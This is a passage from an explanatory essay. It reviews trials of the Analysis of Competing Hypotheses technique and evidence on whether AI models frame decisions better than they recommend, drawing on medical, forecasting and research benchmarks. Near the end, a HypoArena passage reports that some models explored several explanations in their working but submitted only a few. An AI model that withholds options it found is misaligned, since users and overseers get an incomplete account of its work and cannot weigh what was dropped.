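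Step 4 could change this result. Having a job and lacking high social status both count against all four tribes, so an analyst might delete them as useless for telling the tribes apart. The Conda would then lead with −3, and the others would tie on −5. That is the right tribe, but the analyst would have reached it by deleting useful evidence. Each deleted item is two and a half times as likely for an Acanda or Bango as for a Conda or Dengo, so both items favour the Acanda and Bango.

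### What the scoring discards and leaves vague

None of the eight steps requires the analyst to consider base rates, which matter a great deal in Zuma. If the four tribes were equally large, the detainee's characteristics would make the Acanda the most likely tribe at 36 per cent, just ahead of the Conda at 33. But so few people are Acanda that the tribe is actually the least likely. An analyst could add the base rate as another row of the matrix, but it would count no more than any other item.

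Heuer played down supporting evidence because anyone can list many facts consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis. That is a good reason to ignore evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well, but step 4 has already removed that evidence. Some of the remaining support is counted as minuses for the rival hypotheses. When the evidence is neutral towards the rivals, as it mostly is towards B in the example with two hypotheses, the score leaves the support out.

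Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from misapplying the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists can refute hypotheses but never prove them. Popper meant universal claims such as "all swans are white", which one black swan refutes. Intelligence questions are usually about particular cases, such as whether Iran is developing a nuclear weapon, and a single report rarely rules out an answer.

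Adding up scores also treats every item as separate evidence. If two reports of troop movements come from the same informant, they can produce two minuses for one observation. The simple form of Bayes' rule has this weakness too. People with jobs probably tend to have higher social status, but the calculation for Zuma treats the two as unrelated within each tribe. The figures of 8, 15, 46 and 31 per cent depend on this assumption, which Mandel and colleagues acknowledge the task does not require. Unlike the ACH score, Bayes' rule can account for such links if someone estimates them.

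The word "consistent" is also vague. It could mean that the evidence is likely if the hypothesis is true, or that the hypothesis is likely given the evidence, and these two probabilities can differ widely. In Zuma, 75 per cent of the Acanda wear traditional clothing, but only about 8 per cent of the people who wear it are Acanda, so an analyst could defend either a plus or a minus in that cell. "Consistent" could also mean only that the evidence resembles what the analyst expects of such a person.

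These objections apply more to the arithmetic than to Heuer's original chapter. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* calls the count of minuses a rough ranking, and suggests that analysts may replace the pluses and minuses with the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, which is the quantity Bayes' rule needs. The chapter also says that analysts, not the matrix, must make the decision, and that if they disagree with the result, they should look for what they left out.

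### The case for the matrix

Defenders of ACH can accept much of this criticism, because they value the matrix for more than its score. Two analysts who disagree about Iraq can compare their matrices and may find that they differ only over whether Saddam could tolerate losing face. A reader who rejects that assumption can check whether the conclusion holds without it. Artner and colleagues add that the techniques let people with different backgrounds work on a problem together. Davis, quoted in CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen*, took some 20 years to fully appreciate structured analysis, and came to see it as insurance against relying on private reasoning, informal debate and the boss's opinion.

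The matrix also keeps alternatives in view. Heuer's example is India's nuclear tests of 1998, which surprised US agencies that had seen no sign of preparations. Heuer argues that analysts using ACH would have included the hypothesis that India was hiding its preparations, and would have asked whether they could expect to see any. This is plausible, but the right hypothesis is easy to identify after the tests, a problem Heuer's book covers in its chapter on hindsight bias.

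Critics reply that the procedure is slow, and that filling in a matrix takes a great many small judgements, many of which rest on unstated assumptions. Splitting up a judgement can therefore move the guesswork into the matrix's cells. Defenders also rely largely on what Heuer and a later co-author, Randolph Pherson, called face validity, meaning that a technique seems likely to help if it was designed to counter a known error and appears to do so. Agencies adopted the techniques with little testing, and the few controlled trials have had mixed results.

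### Estimating without advising

Intelligence analysts traditionally estimate what is true or likely and leave policy to the officials they serve, partly because the same odds can justify different actions. According to CIA's *Tensions in Analyst Policymaker Relations*, an analyst who thinks the odds are three to one against something will usually call it unlikely and move on, while a policymaker with an agenda may find a one-in-four chance well worth pursuing. In the Zuma task, the Acanda and Conda are hostile and the other two tribes are friendly, so the detainee has a 54 per cent chance of being from a hostile tribe. Whether to release the detainee depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, which the 12 characteristics cannot show.

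ACH still ends in a ranking of hypotheses, which is a verdict on the facts, though not advice on policy. An AI assistant that stopped after step 4 and gave the user the matrix would come closer to framing, but many users would count the minuses to find the most likely hypothesis. Trials of ACH can therefore test whether breaking a judgement into parts helps people reach a verdict, but not whether people decide better when an adviser withholds one. The analysts in these trials also rate the evidence themselves. An assistant would rate it for the user, who might then not give unlikely hypotheses the close attention that Heuer considered a principal advantage of the method.

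## What controlled tests of structured analytic techniques found

The controlled trials most relevant to the first premise tested ACH, and their results are mostly discouraging. In the most detailed trial, analysts who used ACH were much better at judging which evidence was useful, but their conclusions were no better. This is evidence against the claim that breaking a judgement into parts improves it, but it is weaker evidence if the problem is how ACH recombines the parts rather than decomposition in general.

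### A trial with 50 analysts

Mandel and colleagues tested 50 analysts on a training course at a UK intelligence organisation using the Zuma task, in which analysts judge which of four tribes a detainee belongs to. Most were fairly new to the work, with an average of 14 months' experience, and their average age was 28. Half, chosen at random, took a half-day course in ACH and then used its eight steps on the task. The other half took the course afterwards and could use any method they liked, though the instructions asked them to consider how likely each hypothesis was, say which evidence was most diagnostic and explain why they rejected the alternatives.

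At the end, everyone gave a probability for each tribe, then for the detainee being friendly and for the detainee being hostile. They also rated how useful each of the 12 characteristics was. Mandel and colleagues analysed these answers. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined the notes that the analysts made as they worked. The table combines the main results.

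| Measure | ACH group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the evidence | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Average error in the four probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |
| Sum of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

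The actual usefulness of a characteristic is how much knowing it improves the chance of naming the right tribe. A correlation of 1 would mean that an analyst's ratings matched usefulness perfectly, and 0 that they didn't track it at all. The error is the gap, in percentage points, between an analyst's probability for a tribe and the probability given by Bayes' rule, averaged over the four tribes. Some control totals are below 25 because some analysts' notes contained too little to judge.

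The difference in rating the evidence is very large. The control group was more accurate, but that difference could easily be due to chance. If it is real, an analyst picked at random from the ACH group would have a 62 per cent chance of being less accurate than one picked from the control group.

Neither group did well. The analysts beat random guesses between 0 and 100, which would have been off by 33 points on average. But someone who ignored all the evidence and answered 25 per cent for every tribe would have been off by only 13.5 points, and someone who gave the base rates would have been off by just under 10, although they would have picked the wrong tribe.

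These simple answers score well partly because they add up to 100 per cent. The analysts' probabilities for the four tribes added up to far more than that, even though the detainee could belong to only one. When the same analysts judged only whether the detainee was friendly or hostile, their two probabilities added up to 95 per cent with ACH and 98 per cent without, which is nearly right. People tend to assign more total probability when a possibility is split into named parts. ACH did nothing to prevent this and may have made it worse, though the difference between the groups could again be due to chance.

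### Why better ratings did not lead to better answers

In the control group, analysts who rated the evidence more accurately also tended to give more accurate probabilities. In the ACH group, the two were almost unrelated. Mandel and colleagues had not predicted this and want someone to repeat the test. They suggest that analysts using ACH get good practice at spotting useful evidence, because they fill in the matrix by comparing the hypotheses on one item at a time, but have only a crude way to combine the items, which is to count the minuses.

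Small differences in how people use the rating scale can change the result of that count. Suppose three analysts agree that five items are mild evidence against hypothesis A and three are stronger evidence against hypothesis B. All three give A a score of −5. The first analyst rates each item against B at −2, for a total of −6, and concludes that A is more likely. The second uses −2 less readily, rates two of those items at −2 and one at −1, and gets a tie. The third keeps −2 for extreme cases, rates all three at −1, for a total of −3, and concludes that B is more likely.

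Judging by their notes, most analysts in the ACH group did not follow the procedure. Only five of the 25 counted just the evidence against each hypothesis, as they had been trained to do, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides. Dhami and colleagues consider adding up both sides an improvement because it discards less information. Only one analyst applied the rating scale consistently to all the evidence, and 20 ended up with at least two tribes tied. The method in the UK Ministry of Defence's handbook also differs from Heuer's. Analysts score how likely each piece of evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, then add up the scores.

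The trial therefore shows what happens when an organisation trains analysts in ACH and tells them to use it, which may differ from what ACH would achieve if analysts applied it perfectly. Even perfect use might not have helped much here, though, since three of the four tribes tied for first place in the earlier illustration of ACH scoring.

The control group's notes show that 20 of its 25 analysts reorganised the information for themselves, and 16 drew a matrix, nearly all of them in the same layout as ACH. Both groups therefore broke the problem into parts, one by following ACH's prescribed steps and the other by looser methods that analysts devised themselves. This makes the trial stronger evidence against ACH's particular steps than against decomposition in general.

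### Correcting and averaging the answers

Mandel and colleagues got much more accurate probabilities by adjusting them after the analysts had finished. They first made each analyst's four probabilities coherent by replacing them with the closest set that adds up to 100 per cent. If an analyst answered 20, 30, 40 and 30 per cent, which add up to 120, the correction takes 5 points off each. Across all 50 analysts, the correction reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. It also removed nearly all the difference between the groups, because the ACH group's extra error came mostly from probabilities that were too high overall. Dividing each probability by the total would have worked slightly better, leaving an error of 13 points.

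Averaging the corrected probabilities of all 50 analysts then brought the error down to 9 points, 61 per cent less than at the start. Averaging more than three analysts' answers added little further benefit. Giving more weight to analysts whose original answers were more coherent did not help.

Much of the 61 per cent reduction in error came from smoothing out extreme answers, which does not require the analysts to know anything. When the researchers put randomly generated answers through the same process, the error fell by a similar amount. Averaging many random answers pulls the probability of every tribe towards 25 per cent, which happens to be a fairly good answer in this task. The order in which the average ranked the tribes is better evidence that the analysts knew something. It became more accurate as more analysts were added, whereas the order produced by random answers did not.

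Another check suggests that each analyst knew little about which tribe was likelier. The psychologist Jon Baron rescaled the answers to add up to 100, then shuffled each analyst's four probabilities among the tribes. The real answers were off by 13 points on average, and the shuffled ones by 16. If the analysts knew so little, the task has limited power to reveal differences between methods, including any advantage of ACH.

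### Tests with other people and other problems

Analysts in the Zuma task were given exact percentages and told to trust them, which rarely happens in intelligence work. Karvetski and Mandel (2020) used vaguer evidence in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online to judge six graffiti cases in which the suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. Each case included a background check that rated one of these possibilities "likely" or "highly likely", and claims from two informants whose reliability was rated on a scale used by NATO.

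These cases had no correct answers, so the researchers tested whether each person's judgements were consistent with one another. Participants had said beforehand what probability they attached to each phrase and rating. The researchers used these probabilities to calculate what each person should conclude from their own reading of the evidence. Using ACH did not bring people any closer to that conclusion. With or without it, their probabilities added up to more than 100 per cent and stayed too close to 50–50.

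The six cases formed three pairs. The two cases in each pair were identical except that "gang member" and "street artist" were swapped, so a consistent person would swap the two probabilities as well. People using ACH deviated from this by 22 points on average and the control group by 18, a small difference of borderline statistical significance. This is weak evidence against agencies' frequent assumption that a written procedure at least makes analysts more consistent.

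ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. An informant's claim that is as likely to be false as true does not help decide between two hypotheses. Yet in the matrices such a claim counted for about a third as much as one that was certain to be true, so three such claims could nearly cancel out a certain one. The researchers did not ask the control group to rate individual items, so it is unknown whether they made the same mistake.

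Karvetski and Mandel also describe an earlier experiment, run with Irwin, in which people judged the same hypotheses before and after using ACH. Afterward, their probabilities were less coherent and the group's average answer was less accurate. When two items of evidence were perfectly correlated, so that the second added nothing, participants tended to count both. Making the overlap more obvious strengthened this tendency.

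Heuer also meant ACH to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for an answer one already prefers. Lehner and colleagues tested this in 2008 with 24 people divided among four conditions. According to Dhami and colleagues, ACH reduced the bias in people with no experience of analysis but not in experienced analysts, who had shown less of it to begin with. In 2019 Martha Whitesmith found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrives.

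One reason for these results may be that there was often little bias to remove. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, summarise a trial by Maegherman and colleagues with 191 law students. The students read about a suspect who appeared to be guilty and chose which further questions to ask. Those trained in ACH mostly chose questions that might clear the suspect, but so did a control group that had only read about cognitive bias. Both groups then lowered their estimates of guilt by similar amounts. Only about a third of the students trained in ACH said they had used the matrix.

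Dhami and colleagues also tested 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets, using problems designed so that each person's answer showed which evidence they relied on. Two-thirds weighed the evidence on both sides. Nineteen per cent relied only on supporting evidence, the habit Heuer worried about, and 15 per cent relied only on contrary evidence.

A technique that pushes everyone towards contrary evidence could do harm if most people are already balanced. Welton Chang and Philip Tetlock warned in 2016 that correcting a bias can produce its opposite, such as making overconfident analysts underconfident. This is a practical concern because an earlier study cited by Mandel and colleagues found that analysts' strategic forecasts were already underconfident. In 2018 Chang and other colleagues added that agencies concentrate on bias, meaning errors in a consistent direction, and overlook noise,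 meaning random variation between judgements that should agree. They called this "noise neglect". Every cell in a matrix is a separate judgement that can add noise, which fits the results from the paired graffiti cases.

Wilcox and Mandel (2024), in *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique*, examined seven articles describing six experiments. They concluded that ACH as a whole has little or no benefit for the quality of judgement and may harm it, although parts of it might help. They advise agencies not to require analysts to learn or use it. Mandel helped run several of the experiments, so the review is not fully independent, but Whitesmith and Maegherman's team, working separately, did not find a benefit either.

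### Evidence in the techniques' favour

Stephen Coulthart reached a more favourable conclusion in his dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, which reviewed research on 12 techniques using a random sample of more than 2,000 studies. He found moderate to strong evidence for three of them: ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. In a later article, from 2017, he described the evidence base for ACH as highly credible. Mandel and colleagues reject this because the studies of ACH available then, before the larger trials, were small, often lacked a proper control group and hardly ever measured accuracy. Coulthart also found that weighting the evidence seemed to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, which counts against ACH as Heuer designed it.

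A study from 2000 is often cited in ACH's favour. In it, Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, compared structured hypothesis testing with less formal approaches for the Joint Military Intelligence College. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) reports that the structured approach offered a significant advantage. But Artner and colleagues report that it markedly improved accuracy in only one of Folker's two experiments and had little effect in the other.

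In a 2016 pilot study for RAND, Artner and colleagues read 63 finished intelligence reports and looked for signs that the writers had used structured techniques. They found them in six of 29 reports from the CIA, four of 14 from the National Intelligence Council and eight of 20 from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Those 18 reports generally covered a broader range of possible outcomes. The others tended to predict a single outcome, usually that current trends would continue, and often left their assumptions unexamined.

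This is the most encouraging result for framing, because much of the purpose of a framing is to cover more of the possibilities, but the evidence is weak. Analysts chose whether to use a technique, and those who did may have been more thorough anyway or had topics that called for it. Many of the 18 papers used alternative scenarios, and a paper built around several scenarios will naturally discuss several outcomes. None visibly used ACH, so the study doesn't contradict the trials. It also didn't check whether the broader papers were more accurate. Artner and colleagues mention two earlier experiments by Tetlock in which developing scenarios made people's predictions worse.

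Defenders of scenarios reply that agencies don't use them to make predictions. Artner and colleagues compare intelligence work, on this view, to that of a football scout, who helps a coach understand and beat the other team but isn't there to predict the score. On that view, a paper can be useful without a prediction if it prepares the reader for what might happen. A framing could be useful in the same way, but a trial would have to measure how well it prepared readers, and the RAND study included no readers.

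Stromer-Galley, Rossini and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible versus structured support for reasoning*, suggest that the fixed order of steps may be the problem. They compared people reasoning unaided, people using a typical technique with steps in a set order, and people using TRACE, the researchers' own flexible technique, in a web application. The flexible technique led to better reasoning than either alternative. This is evidence that some kinds of structure help, although the study measured the quality of people's reasoning, which the Zuma trial shows does not always match the accuracy of their conclusions.

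### Small samples, tidy problems and the aim of transparency

One of the three main replies that supporters of structured techniques make to the trials is that the samples were too small to show a benefit. The Zuma trial had 25 analysts in each group, and its results are compatible with anything from ACH reducing the average error by 2 points to ACH increasing it by 11. A small benefit remains possible, but a large one on that task is unlikely. The larger trials with graduates and law students did not find a benefit either, though few if any of those participants were analysts.

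Another reply is that real intelligence problems are much messier. Mandel and colleagues agree, but see no reason why a technique that fails on an easy problem should succeed on a hard one. Their argument is convincing for the later steps of ACH, in which the analyst combines the evidence, but less so for the first two, listing the hypotheses and listing the evidence. The Zuma task supplied both lists, so it could not test whether ACH helps analysts think of possibilities they would otherwise miss, which was the benefit Heuer had in mind when discussing India's nuclear tests.

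Few trials have tested whether structured techniques improve coverage of the possible hypotheses, and the question is still largely open. Dhami and colleagues mention two reports by Kretz and colleagues, who counted how many hypotheses 27 junior engineers came up with. Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) did not consistently produce more hypotheses than the two techniques they compared it with. But the sample was very small, and some of the engineers assigned to other techniques already knew ACH.

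The remaining reply is that the aim is transparency rather than accuracy, since colleagues can use a matrix to see where they disagree. In the notes from the Zuma trial, 15 of the 25 ACH users checked how far their conclusion depended on particular assumptions, compared with one analyst in the control group. This gives the reply some support, because those checks would be useful to a reader.

But nine of the 25 ACH users reached a final conclusion that did not match their own matrix, so the matrix would have misled anyone who relied on it to understand their reasoning. In the control group, every conclusion that the researchers could check matched the working. Dhami and colleagues found little evidence of better collaboration. In one study, nine groups of three students used a shared version of ACH. Confirmation bias persisted in every type of group and was strongest where the members had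 started with similar beliefs, but the study had no comparison group without ACH.

### What carries over to an AI assistant

The trials do not support the stronger version of the first premise, that breaking a judgement into parts improves it. They do not fully support the weaker version, that doing so is harmless, because ACH may have done some harm. Much of that possible harm comes from features that an AI assistant need not copy, such as ignoring base rates and counting only the evidence against each hypothesis. The gap between judging the parts and judging the whole is harder to avoid, because an assistant that frames a decision leaves the user to combine the parts. Control analysts who could combine the parts however they liked chose the right tribe only a third of the time.

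So an accurate account of staffing, travel times and costs may not help the hospital board make a better decision about the maternity ward. A developer who checked only whether the considerations were true and relevant could approve an assistant that leaves its users no better off. Participants in the trials judged what was true or how likely it was, so the trials cannot show whether describing a trade-off, such as the one between short journeys and well-practised staff, helps people decide which they care about more.

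The analysts in the trials built the decomposition themselves, whereas an assistant would supply it ready-made. This could remove some of the problems, because software can complete every step, include the base rates and apply the same rating scale throughout. But it could also remove the one clear benefit. The ACH group probably learned to recognise useful evidence by making the 48 separate ratings that the Zuma matrix requires, and someone who only reads those ratings may not learn the same thing.

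The nearest evidence on ready-made decompositions comes from another experiment in the 2024 paper by Dhami and colleagues. They gave 161 staff and students at a UK university problems with two hypotheses and 12 items of evidence, already marked for how consistent each item was with each hypothesis. One group saw the usual ACH matrix, with hypotheses across the top. Another saw the same matrix turned on its side, with a row for each hypothesis, and a third read the information as text. In the main problem, people who looked only at supporting evidence would choose hypothesis A, and people who took account of the contrary evidence would choose B.

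Of those given the usual matrix, 62 per cent chose A, compared with 67 per cent of those who read the text and only 39 per cent of those whose matrix gave each hypothesis its own row. The researchers suggest that reading across a row, one hypothesis at a time, is easier than keeping track of several at once. The layout did not affect whether people took account of the evidence's credibility. The experiment used a single abstract problem, and most participants were students aged about 20, so the advantage of rows may not hold elsewhere. But every group was given the same correct analysis, and many people in each still overlooked half of it. No participants rated the evidence themselves, so the experiment cannot show whether doing so is better than being given the analysis.

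The coherence correction may be the easiest finding to use. Suppose the chair of the hospital board puts the chance of filling all three midwife posts within a year at 50 per cent, the chance of filling one or two at 40 per cent, and the chance of filling none at 30 per cent. An assistant could point out that these add up to 120 per cent and ask the chair to revise them. It could also collect estimates from three board members separately and average them. Neither step requires the assistant to say what it thinks will happen or what the board should do. The result would still show which outcome is most likely, but based on the board's own estimates.

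## Are AI models more accurate at framing than at recommending?

The argument's second premise is that AI models frame choices more reliably than they recommend options. Support for it varies with the kind of decision. The best models now roughly match skilled people on questions whose answers can be checked later, such as forecasts, and there is little sign that they frame these questions better than they answer them. The premise is most plausible for moral choices, because models' verdicts on those can change with the wording of the question.

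### Why a longer list looks more accurate

Suppose a model's single answer is right 60 per cent of the time, and its list of five possible answers contains the right one 90 per cent of the time. Much of that gap exists because the list has five chances to be right, rather than because the model is better at listing than at answering. If the list includes the single answer, it can't score lower, and each extra item can only raise its score. Even a model with no skill shows this pattern. If ten diagnoses are equally likely, one random guess is right 10 per cent of the time, while a list of five different random guesses contains the right answer 50 per cent of the time.

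The value of the list depends on how often the reader picks the right answer from it. Someone who follows the single answer is right in 60 cases out of 100. Someone who uses the list can be right in at most 90, and beats the single answer only by picking correctly in more than 60 of those 90 cases, or two-thirds. Picking at random would give 18 right answers. In general, if the single answer is right at rate *s* and the list contains the right answer at rate *l*, the list is better only for readers who, when it contains the right answer, pick it at a rate above *s* ÷ *l*. Tests of models alone can't measure whether people do this.

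This threshold rises as models' verdicts improve. In *Comparative Expert Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models for Pediatric Rash Diagnosis*, three AI systems each made one attempt at 15 cases of childhood rash. Grok put the correct diagnosis first in 13 cases, Gemini in 12 and ChatGPT in nine. These figures are rough because there were so few cases. Suppose each system could also produce a list that contained the correct diagnosis 95 per cent of the time. A doctor would have to choose correctly from ChatGPT's list 63 per cent of the time, and from Grok's 91 per cent, to do better than following the first answer.

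A stricter scoring rule that requires the whole list to be right can make the same model look bad at listing. Suppose a question offers ten possible diagnoses, several of them correct, and a model rightly includes or excludes each one 85 per cent of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it gets all ten right only about 20 per cent of the time (0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20).

A fair test of the premise would separate serious flaws from trivial ones, but neither rule does. Leaving melanoma off a list of possible causes could lead to a patient's death, while leaving off one of several harmless kinds of mole probably wouldn't change the treatment.

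### Lists and final answers in medicine

In medicine, researchers can score a model's list of possible diagnoses and its final diagnosis on the same cases. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The first questions in each case ask for a *differential diagnosis*, a list of the conditions that could explain the symptoms, and later ones cover tests, the final diagnosis and treatment. Medical students matched the models' replies to the manual's multiple-choice options and gave full credit only if a reply included every correct option and no incorrect one.

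By that standard, models often failed more than 80 per cent of the questions on differential diagnosis, and they did best on the final diagnosis. Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too early, whereas doctors keep several possibilities open and narrow them down. Heuer also criticised intelligence analysts for settling too early. If Rao and colleagues are right, the premise is false for diagnosis, because models are better at giving the final answer than at laying out the alternatives.

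But the scoring rule accounts for much of that failure rate. The models averaged between 81 and 90 per cent accuracy across all the questions, so they must have earned partial credit on many that counted as failures. Their accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower on differential diagnosis than on final diagnosis. That gap is still substantial, but a final diagnosis is usually a single condition, which leaves less to get wrong, and the models had seen more of the case by the time they had to name it.

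The models are also dated, since the researchers finished their analysis in December 2025. They left optional reasoning settings off, so some models could not work through a case at length before replying. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, but Rao and colleagues found that the weakness in differential diagnosis persisted.

Results differ greatly under a more lenient standard. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* evaluates nearly 1,500 replies that an AI system gave to clinicians in African primary care. Of these, 83 per cent considered alternative diagnoses well or rightly agreed with the clinician's own list. Another 15 per cent were incomplete. For example, a reply about a five-year-old with a month of snoring and a runny nose focused on sinusitis and didn't mention enlarged adenoids. Only 1.6 per cent had major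 gaps or were misleading, such as one that left out a pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with abdominal pain.

This evaluation comes closer to counting the flaws that matter, and by that measure the system's lists look fairly safe. But the task was easier, because the clinician had already assessed the patient and the system could get full marks by agreeing. The evaluation also doesn't show how often the same system's verdicts would have been seriously wrong, so we can't compare them with its lists.

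AI models sometimes list the correct diagnosis but choose another as their final answer. Google's Gemini lost points for this in *Artificial Intelligence Clinical Reasoning in Board-Style Clinical Vignettes*, which used ten cases in the style of a medical licensing exam. ChatGPT sometimes made the same error, and missed other diagnoses altogether. Showing a doctor the full list instead of only the final answer would have revealed the correct diagnosis in the first kind of case, but not in the second.

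AI models may be poor at both framing and recommending in very hard cases. *Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network* covers 90 patients, half of whom had waited more than seven years for their evaluation to end. Two models reached the diagnosis in 13 and 10 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent for an earlier clinical review, and gave helpful lists of possible diagnoses in 23 and 17 per cent. Each model gave neither a correct diagnosis nor a helpful list in most cases. The lists scored higher partly because a list could count as helpful if it included a closely related condition but not the correct one.

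### Comparing sets of hypotheses

Many investigations, unlike most diagnoses, have no answer key. When engineers see a burst of server errors, for example, several explanations may be worth checking, and no list of them is uniquely correct. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HypoArena, a benchmark that tests how well models propose such explanations. It has 988 cases from six fields: biomedicine, machine learning, social science, finance, computer operations and accident investigation.

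The researchers started from finished documents, such as scientific papers and official accident reports. An AI model rewrote each one to leave out the conclusions but keep the facts, and a second AI agent checked that the new version did not reveal the answer. Human experts inspected 60 cases and approved 92 per cent. Each of the 15 models tested then read the facts, proposed hypotheses, and gave evidence or a test plan for each one.

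An AI judge compared the proposals two at a time without knowing which model had written them. It made each comparison twice, with the order reversed, to cancel out any preference for whichever came first. The researchers converted the results into chess-style ratings, starting at 1,500. The judge also scored each proposal separately from 1 to 5 against a written rubric covering qualities such as breadth, insight and grounding in the facts. The reference in the table, which competed anonymously, is a set of hypotheses that an AI model extracted from the original documents.

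| Competitor | Rating from main judge | Rating from second judge | Average rubric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,654 (1st of 16) | 1,622 (1st) | 4.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,653 (2nd) | 1,610 (2nd) | 4.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,631 (3rd) | 1,566 (3rd) | 4.73 |
| Reference | 1,591 (4th) | 1,529 (7th) | 4.85 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,290 (16th) | 1,306 (16th) | 4.08 |

Three models ranked above the reference, but this is weak evidence that they now frame investigations better than experts do, because the reference is a poor stand-in for an expert. GPT-5.4, one of the competing models, extracted it, and its instructions for accident reports were to avoid repeating the investigators' official cause. The reference's rank also depended heavily on the scoring method. It came fourth with one judge, seventh with another and first on the rubric.

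The models received similar scores on the rubric. Every average fell between 4.0 and 4.9, and in the three scientific fields at least 95 per cent of individual scores were 4 or higher. Zhong and colleagues suggest that when there is no correct answer, a judge finds it easier to prefer one of two proposals than to give either a low mark. A developer who tests an assistant's framings only with a rubric could therefore give mediocre work high marks.

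Pairwise comparison worked better for ranking models. Experts in three of the fields made 1,500 comparisons, and their overall ranking was very close to the AI judge's, although the experts and the judge agreed much less in biomedicine than in finance. Individual comparisons were less reliable. The two AI judges agreed on only about two-thirds of them, so one such judgement isn't enough to decide whether a particular framing is good enough to show to a user.

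Zhong and colleagues also gave the models 12 structured analytic techniques to use as tools, including ACH, devil's advocacy and a check on assumptions. Nine of the 15 models improved and six got worse. Kimi K2.5 gained the most, at 88 points, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost the most, at nearly 60. Stronger models were no more or less likely to benefit than weaker ones. Trials with human analysts had not found a consistent benefit from ACH either.

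One reason for the losses may be that some models, while using the techniques, explored several plausible explanations in their working but submitted only a few of them. This would be a serious fault in an assistant that frames decisions, because a user can't consider an option that the assistant found and then dropped. Designers could check for it by comparing the model's working with its final reply.

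HypoArena shows that models differ greatly in how well they frame an investigation, but it provides only indirect evidence that they frame more accurately than they recommend. Zhong and colleagues didn't ask the models for verdicts on the same cases, so there are no verdicts to compare the framings with. They also didn't check whether the hypotheses were true, so a false explanation could win if it was specific, insightful and consistent with the facts provided. The 625 scientific cases called for one hypothesis each, so only the other 363 cases tested whether a model could cover several possibilities.

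### Forecasts and experiments with a clear result

Models' verdicts are easiest to assess when events soon show whether they were right. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a regular contest called FutureEval in which AI bots compete with ten professional forecasters. The questions are about events in the following months, such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to rule out chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

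In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion about a separate benchmark. Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters (people with exceptional records of predicting events), disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It has not found AI models equal to superforecasters in its own work for clients, though it acknowledges that the sample is small. It also says that Metaculus's professional forecasters lead AI models by a large margin, which was broadly true until mid-2025 but not in either of the 2026 contests.

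These results describe the best systems. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer contest, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. A person who asks an ordinary assistant for a forecast may get a much worse one than the headline result suggests.

Good forecasting is useful whether an assistant frames a choice or recommends an option, because a framing can include probabilities, such as the chance of filling the midwife posts within a year. The contest results therefore give designers a reason to include a model's judgments about facts, but they don't show that a model would be good at weighing those facts against what the town wants.

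AI research provides a test that is closer to recommending a course of action. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had models choose experiments for eight tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model described an experiment, a separate AI agent ran it and reported the result, and the model decided what to try next. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best attempt became the standard for that task.

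The strongest model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.4), measured by the computing time needed to reach the same score. Its attempts cost an average of $282 each, compared with $9,123 for the experts. Choosing the next experiment amounts to a recommendation, since the model must choose one course of action from many. On these tasks at least, models' recommendations are now very good.

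The tasks suit a machine unusually well because each experiment quickly gets a reliable score. Jaffe and Sherburn created versions of four tasks in which the model didn't know how its work would be scored. The two models they tried were about half as efficient on these versions. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, but a drop is what one would expect. The hospital board gets even less feedback, since it can close the ward only once and will never learn how the alternative would have turned out.

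Jaffe and Sherburn also noticed that Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment. The strongest experts began by repeating the same experiment to measure how much the results varied, and then ignored any improvement smaller than that. An assistant that skipped this check might tell the hospital board that a rise in emergencies last year was an important consideration when it was only normal variation.

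### Choosing which question matters

TasteVal gave models the research problems, so it didn't test whether they can tell which problems are worth solving. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) tested this in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but they mostly failed to choose better questions.

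This counts against the premise if choosing a research question is like finding a crux. Both require a sense of which answers would matter, whereas designing a study means working out how best to proceed once someone has fixed the question. The comparison is loose, though, because a good research question has to be new and interesting to other scholars, while a crux only has to affect one decision. A model could fail at choosing research questions and still identify a crux, such as the fact that a maternity ward can't run without midwives.

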